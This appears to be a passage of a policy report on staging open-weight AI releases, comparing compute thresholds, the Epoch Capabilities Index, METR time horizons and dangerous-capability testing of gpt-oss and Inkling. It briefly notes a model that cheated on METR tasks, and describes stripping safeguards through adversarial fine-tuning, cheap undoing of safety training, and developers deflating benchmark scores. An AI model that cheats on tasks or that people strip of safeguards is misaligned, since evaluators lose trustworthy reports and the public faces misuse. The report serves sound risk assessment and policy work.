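California's legislature had passed a more demanding bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety measures from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

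Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, had made a fuller version of this argument that July in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were increasingly outperforming larger ones, and developers could improve a finished model considerably with fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools, which add little or nothing to training compute. She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She recommended that governments, if they used compute at all, adjust the thresholds to each year's models and combine them with other measures of risk.

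The evidence since then mostly supports her view that the measure is weak. Her moving threshold is less convincing as a way to limit misuse. If it covers only the most compute-intensive models released each year, it will rise as the largest training runs grow, and a model that would have needed review one year could be exempt the next while being just as dangerous.

Defenders of compute thresholds make a narrower claim than the one Hooker attacks. Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, but not to settle what precautions those models need. Compute costs little to measure, and because developers have to reserve chips well in advance, they can usually estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission therefore expects providers to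 make an estimate before the main run and to notify it within two weeks once they know that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The accuracy a filter needs depends on what happens to the models it misses. If the filter misses a hosted model, the regulator can ask its developer for tests later and the company can restrict access. If the developer has published the weights, finding the mistake later does little good. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring some developers to plan for tests, but a poor one for letting everyone below the threshold publish weights without testing.

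Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, although its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. His two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 requires much less. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. The legislature also accepted part of his objection to the earlier bill. According to AGORA's copy of the law, it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation.

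### Official positions in 2026

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, beginning with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two considerations favour training compute, but the third may not. The department must also assess whether the definition still describes models at the frontier. It has no explicit duty to look for dangerous models below the threshold, the risk Newsom had raised.

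*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose text dates from July, would adopt the same 10²⁶ threshold nationally and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same way.

The White House moved away from compute thresholds with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to develop classified tests that would identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, and to define the term by 1 August. The government asks companies for 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. A small distilled model could qualify under such tests if it were good enough at attacking software, whereas no current compute threshold would be sure to cover it. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the process is voluntary and could miss models if major developers decline to take part or agencies draw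 the criteria too narrowly.

The European Commission may also move partly towards measuring capability directly. Its guidelines allow for the future use of benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act lets it add benchmarks to the test for systemic risk. The Commission is still looking for measures that smaller companies could apply fairly easily.

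## The Epoch Capabilities Index: staging by a general capability score

Parameter count and training compute both describe how a developer made a model. A release rule could instead use a score for what the model can do, which would also reflect gains from better data, distillation and post-training. A single benchmark is a poor basis for such a rule, because models soon approach its maximum score and many pairs of models have no benchmark results in common. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is meant to solve both problems by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model.

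### How the index puts models on one scale

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the rating system in chess, where players and chess puzzles can have ratings on the same scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

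A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level all score near 0% and models far above it near 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes only between models whose capability is near its difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives

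C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

The first model's capability is 145.4 + 0.364/0.08, or about 150. The second's is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, also about 150. The two models are equally capable on this scale, although they were given different tests and their scores differ by 13 percentage points.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. If other models show a similar drop, FrontierMath must be the harder test. Ho and colleagues fitted their original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

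The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute, so models from different companies and years can be placed on the same scale.

These are some of Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
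|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 131.0 | 125.3–132.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
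| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142.4 | 139.1–144.2 |

Within the Llama family, the index ranks models in the same order as parameter count. Outside it, the two rankings differ where the evidence suggests they should. Phi-4 scores about the same as the largest Llama model, R1 scores more than 6 points above another model built on the same base, and Gemma 4 31B scores 13 points above a model with 13 times as many parameters.

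### A rule based on distance from the best open model

A stage rule based on marginal risk might let a developer publish a model's weights only if the model scores at most 3 ECI points above the best model with public weights.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months.

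These two figures are not quite consistent. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so 8 points correspond to nearly seven months of progress. The mismatch arises partly because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, which is the safer figure for a release rule.

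Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how the rule would work. K3 scored 157.3, while GLM-5.2, probably the best open model before it, scored 152.0. With a 3-point margin, the limit would have been 155.0 and Moonshot would have had to keep K3's weights private. With a 6-point margin, Moonshot could have published them. Once K3's weights were public, the limit under the 3-point rule would have risen to 160.3, whether or not Moonshot had followed the rule. OpenAI could then have released the weights of GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 158.9, but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1.

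A single developer that ignores the rule therefore loosens it for everyone, and so do developers that obey it. For example, five releases in a year, each 3 points above the last, would raise open capability by 15 points, slightly more than the frontier rises in a year. OpenAI's argument for releasing the largest GPT-2 had the same weakness, because it was based only on the latest step.

A fixed limit would avoid this. Its meaning would also change less over time than that of a compute threshold, since the score already reflects improvements in training methods. But someone would have to decide at what score a model is too dangerous to release, and the index contains no information about that.

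### Margins of error as large as the margin in the rule

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133.0 to 138.0. At 14 points a year, that 5-point range equals about four months of frontier progress, which is roughly how far open models lag behind closed ones on average.

K3's interval is also 5 points wide, from 154.7 to 159.7. If the scores of the best open model and a new model are each uncertain by ±2.5 points, and their errors are independent, the difference between the scores is uncertain by about ±3.5 points. A new model that appears to be 3 points ahead could be from about 0.5 points behind to 6.5 points ahead. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because all the intervals depend on the same benchmark difficulties and some of the errors cancel. It is still too wide to enforce a 3-point margin with much confidence.

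Models with few or inconsistent results have much wider intervals. The interval for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models from August 2025, runs from 127.5 to 139.4, a range equal to about ten months of progress. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. In the data for Epoch AI's January-to-May analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both released in April, had no index score yet. To stage a release by its index score, a developer would have to run the benchmarks itself beforehand or give an outside tester early access.

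Scores can also change after release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Between the data for that analysis and the data of 1 September, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 9, although both names still referred to the same models. A rule would have to specify which edition of the index applies, and a developer that narrowly passed could fail under the scores published a few months later.

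### Effort settings, choice of tests and incentives

The score also depends on how long a model reasons. An older version of the index had a separate score for each reasoning effort setting, and GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 on medium effort. The newer data have one score per model, so GPT-5.2 has the same score with no reasoning as at its highest setting. A single score is easier to use in a rule, but for open-weight models it should be the score at the highest setting.

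Different general indexes can give different results. Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 running at low effort on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but Epoch AI puts it 7.6 points below GPT-5, a gap equal to more than six months of progress. The effort setting may explain some of the difference, and the choice of benchmarks the rest. Epoch AI's interval for Gemma is well below GPT-5's score of 150, so the published margin of error does not seem to include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

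Developers can raise a score by training for the benchmarks in the index, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests. Under a relative rule, if the best open model has an inflated score, the limit rises for every other developer, and they can publish weights whose real lead over that model is larger than the gap in scores.

A developer seeking an early release would want its own model to score low. It could test the model at low effort, spend little time on the software that connects it to tools, or publish too few results for the model to receive a score. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, but it designed the index to track progress, not to police releases. A regulator would need outsiders to run a fixed set of tests, including private ones, at high effort.

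### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures general capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate.

A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than an index score of 157, and the two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, and found an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

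Time horizons are less precise than the index, at least for the strongest models, and can be too uncertain to assign a model to a release stage. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or about four and a half doublings. At the launch-time conversion, that would be about 23 points on the ECI, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

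### Whether the general score tracks dangerous skills

Even a precise score would be of limited use if dangerous skills did not rise with it. There is some reason to expect they do, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but these figures are inflated because every one of those benchmarks feeds into the index.

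The general index is weak evidence of how well a model can attack software. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, its benchmarks include almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on two kinds of AISI's own cyber tests. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require more than ten years' experience in security. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. The main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares the results with the models' general scores.

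| Open model | ECI | Narrow tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155.0) | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 (ECI 150.0) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (ECI 146.9) |

GLM-5.2's general score lies between those of the two Claude models it matched, so the ECI would have predicted its cyber ability well. It would also have predicted DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance well on narrow tasks, but not on the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than a model with a lower general score. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

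Overall, AISI puts the two open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for general capability show the gap widening slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The two organisations measured different models by different methods, so this is only weak evidence that the gaps can move separately.

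The general score overestimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability, which is a less serious failure for a staging rule than underestimating a dangerous skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing code to exploit known flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted to selected partners, was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

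GPT-5.5 also has a general score of 158.7, slightly below the 160.1 that the general trend gives for its release date. It was close to the trend in general capability and ahead of the trend at exploiting software. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI fitted the two trends to different periods, but a stage rule based on the general index would not have detected the difference. An early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score.

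The cyber trend itself is hard to estimate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. A regulator that had converted general scores into expected cyber ability in November would have had to redo the conversion within three months.

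"Cyber" also covers more than one skill. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance at exploiting flaws, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Developers' priorities can also make a model better or worse at specific skills than its general score predicts. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have done better at programming than their general scores predict in most generations. The effect is much larger for specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has a general score of 95.6, while Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size released on the same day in November 2023, has a score of 117.0. A model built for attacking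 software could similarly have a low general score and still be very dangerous.

A general score could overrate the risk of biological misuse from small models, to the extent that such misuse depends on obscure facts. Small models have caught up in reasoning much faster than in recall.

### A trigger for closer testing

These problems are less serious if the score is used only to decide which models need closer examination, as training compute is in Heim and Koessler's proposal. A false alarm then leads to some extra testing, which can correct the error before release. Using the index also takes little extra work, since it relies mostly on benchmarks that developers and outside groups already run. Anthropic has used its own version, with both internal and public benchmarks, in the safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index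 (ECI)*.

As with a compute filter, missing a model matters most before an open release, so the trigger should be low and apply to the upper end of a model's interval instead of its central score. If regulators set the trigger at 150, the level of GPT-5, MiniMax-M3 would need testing because its upper limit is 150.5, even though its score is 147.8. Gemma 4 31B, with an upper limit of 144.2, would not. A model with too few results for a score would need testing by default.

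The trigger would also need an exception for specialised models, as Executive Order 14110 had for biology. A rule based on the ECI could require tests for any model with substantial training in software exploitation or biology, whatever its general score. The same should apply to a new version that a developer makes by training a model further, such as GLM-5.3.

A trigger's value depends on the tests that follow it, and those tests are also going out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as warning that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Many of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to saturation that the two models looked about equal. The gap became clear only after researchers published harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

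## gpt-oss and Inkling: deciding releases by tests of dangerous capability

A developer that tests a model's dangerous skills directly does not have to infer them from a general score. OpenAI took this approach in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss after several years of keeping its main language models closed. It published the weights of two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day. In 2019 it had released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months and used the smaller ones to help judge the larger ones. For gpt-oss it mainly tested the larger model, assuming that the smaller one was less capable, as is usually the case within a model family.

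OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision. The first, an absolute limit, was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

### The "High" threshold and the simulated attacker

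OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, classes a capability as High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model qualifies if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High in biology and chemistry. It had judged o3, an earlier closed model, to be below that level.

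*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI instead used adversarial fine-tuning. It made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. It kept all these versions private.

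The imagined attacker had expertise in machine learning, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which most real attackers would not have.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, gives a reason to use this kind of test on larger models in particular. It reports that removing the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters added more dangerous capability as size grew. Testing only the released version therefore underestimates dangerous capability most in the largest models.

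### Biology: close to o3, slightly ahead of open models

OpenAI ran four biology tests and compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| What the test covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
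| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Significantly better |

The model did worse than human experts at finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had prepared training data to address that weakness. On four other tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing.

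These comparisons probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over other open models. OpenAI retrained its own model but not the others, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from R1-0528 or Kimi K2. This error makes a release decision more cautious. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b also beat the open models on TroubleshootingBench, although R1 has more than five times as many parameters. A size limit between the two would have allowed the release of gpt-oss-120b, which did better on this test, and blocked R1.

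Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common answer from many attempts on one biology test, the multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how, and found no gain. The same method had helped R1's distilled models a great deal in mathematics.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from further training

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It trained the model on 264 of them and held back the professional-level set for the final test. The training raised the score on that set by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored lower than o3.

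OpenAI also used five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too early. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

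OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned models had not reached High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests.

### A threshold that outsiders could not see

METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, probably because it considered one of the most urgent, to set clear criteria for High capability, only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them or the reasons for them.

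This matters because much of the case for release rests on a comparison with o3. According to METR, o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. OpenAI had corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that overestimated models' performance, and retested all the models. A reader who knows only that gpt-oss scored below o3, and that o3 was below High, can't tell how far gpt-oss was from the threshold.

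The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also did not ask what a group with more resources might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

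### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines Lab made a similar decision about Inkling and its smaller sibling Inkling Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of evidence. The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models' results were similar to those of other open models.

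Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. None found capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

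Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI removed refusals, and these versions remained comparable to existing open models on its cyber and weapons-related tests. Unlike OpenAI, it does not describe going on to train the models to be better at biology or hacking, so its study is weaker evidence about the worst case. It also reports conclusions without scores, so readers cannot tell how close the results were.

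Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk. It recognised that equal test scores were not enough to show this, and also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use.

### Stages by access, without a rule for moving between them

For future models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps:

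| Stage | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limited interface | Selected defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model |
| General interface | The public, with monitoring | See how people try to misuse it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders at first | Build defensive tools by retraining the model |
| Weights | Anyone | Full use, with no monitoring or withdrawal |

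Some safety researchers would also be able to examine the model's inner workings before the public could. The stages can come in a different order, and a model does not have to reach the last one.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can see what happens when people alter the model, and can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The stage also has risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning interface.

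The plan does not yet include criteria for moving a model forward. Thinking Machines lists the open questions: what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should pause the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It intends to publish a more detailed framework. Until then, the stages order the forms of access but do not determine which model belongs at which stage. OpenAI's size-based schedule ordered the models clearly, but size was a poor measure of danger.

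### Deep Ignorance: the same size with different dangerous knowledge

Thinking Machines hopes that developers can separate dangerous knowledge from general ability. The best evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data with most text related to biological threats removed.

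A program first searched every document for terms from a list drawn from biology papers and flagged those containing at least two, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A small language model then selected which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, including much harmless science.

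The team measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself hazardous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second format, which did not show the model the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general tests.

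All of these models had the same number of parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP each. They would therefore look practically identical by parameter count, training compute or a general capability score, and only a test of the dangerous knowledge itself can distinguish them.

The difference also persisted after extensive retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

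In absolute terms this is still a small obstacle. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can do that could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. They say it cost more than $200,000 to create the test questions and accompanying collection of papers, and genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

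Filtering also doesn't protect against information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them the relevant passage. An extra safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it directly. That is a fair point about single facts, but a capable model could still help someone interpret and combine them.

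### Why filtering seemed not to work for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data it had not cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. If a thousand documents contain a fact, roughly 500 of them will remain after the cut, which may be enough for a model to learn it.

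O'Brien and colleagues' results may not carry over to stronger models either. The researchers deliberately used modest models and stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the public test questions. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because biology depends on specific findings that appear in particular documents, whereas attacking software draws on the same knowledge as writing and defending it. A developer could plausibly use filtering to justify a more open stage for a model with a biological risk, but there is little evidence yet that it would help with a cyber risk.

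### Marginal risk when the baseline keeps rising

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives. But as with the largest GPT-2, each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could reach High capability without any one being clearly more capable than those already available.

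The baseline set by existing open models has risen quickly since gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. In 2026 the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. It has a higher general score than GPT-5, which came out after o3. If a developer now had to show only that its model added little to existing open models, it could release one much more capable than the model OpenAI used for comparison in 2025.

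An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, prevents this drift, and a developer can apply it alongside the marginal standard. The two standards lead to different decisions in two situations. If a model is below the limit but much more capable than every open model, the absolute standard allows its release, while a strict marginal standard would at least call for delay. If a model is above the limit but no more capable than one that people have already downloaded, the marginal standard allows its release and the absolute one does not.

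The second situation is harder. Withholding such a model prevents little harm if attackers can easily use the existing one instead. But models with equal scores can still differ in practice, since far more people can run a small model than a large one. Wallace and colleagues add that models can differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they invent facts. Comparing scores would also miss a risk raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

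The result also depends on which models a release is compared with. OpenAI used o3 partly to estimate what an attacker could get from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. SaferAI's results suggest that this estimate can be too high. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. If attackers can't get a closed model's full ability, comparing an open release with that ability understates how much the release adds to what they can do. Thinking Machines avoided this problem by comparing Inkling with open models.

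### Abilities that testers miss, or that come later

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better tester might find it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic, and that further training on large amounts of biology text might have added knowledge their method did not. O'Brien and colleagues also say their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.

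OpenAI can reply that it had better training methods than almost any attacker. For cybersecurity, it tried several other ways of improving the score, and none added more than four percentage points, which was too little to bring gpt-oss level with o3. This is good evidence about what an attacker could have achieved in 2025, but weaker evidence about later years, because the downloaded weights remain available while training methods improve.

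GLM-5.3 illustrates the risk, since Z.ai more than tripled GLM-5.2's result on ExploitGym through post-training alone. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain from their own cyber training to the extensive training gpt-oss had already received, but GLM-5.2 was also a finished model and still had far more room for improvement. Someone else with GLM-5.2's weights and similar skill might have made some of the same progress.

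A developer can allow for this by publishing the weights only if the model scores well below the danger level. The right margin is hard to set because it depends on how much post-training and tools will improve over the years that people use the model. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can repeat the tests and tighten the restrictions.

### The cost of testing and who does it

Removing a model's safeguards costs much less than testing thoroughly for the consequences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. OpenAI's study needed specialist datasets, expert baselines, simulated networks and the company's own training system. Small developers could reasonably object that having to run such tests would keep them from releasing anything.

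Developers can reuse some of this work. Dombrowski and colleagues have published tools for measuring the effect of removing safeguards, and many developers could use the same test questions and simulated networks. Requiring the work only for models above a set general score would also exempt most of the weakest models.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. OpenAI and Thinking Machines each designed their own tests, chose their reviewers and made the final decision. METR's comments led to changes in the gpt-oss tests, but it had no power over the release. Özcan and colleagues understate METR's part when they describe the decision as made without external oversight. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time.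 The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data and auditing models with full access the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

Most developers of open models do much less than OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and examined 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer was known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

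These counts show that the practice is rare, but they don't show that the untested models are dangerous. They weaken the marginal-risk argument because a developer that compares its model with other open models is usually using ones whose worst-case abilities nobody measured before release. The developer may have to measure those abilities itself.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several proposals would turn such tests into a general system, but they differ over who should judge a model:

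| Proposal | Who judges the model | What allows more openness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | The developer, with outside testers | Evidence about the model and the readiness of defenders |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers and evaluators working to common standards | Demonstrated safety for the model's level of capability |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | Passing a risk evaluation, followed by release on a schedule |

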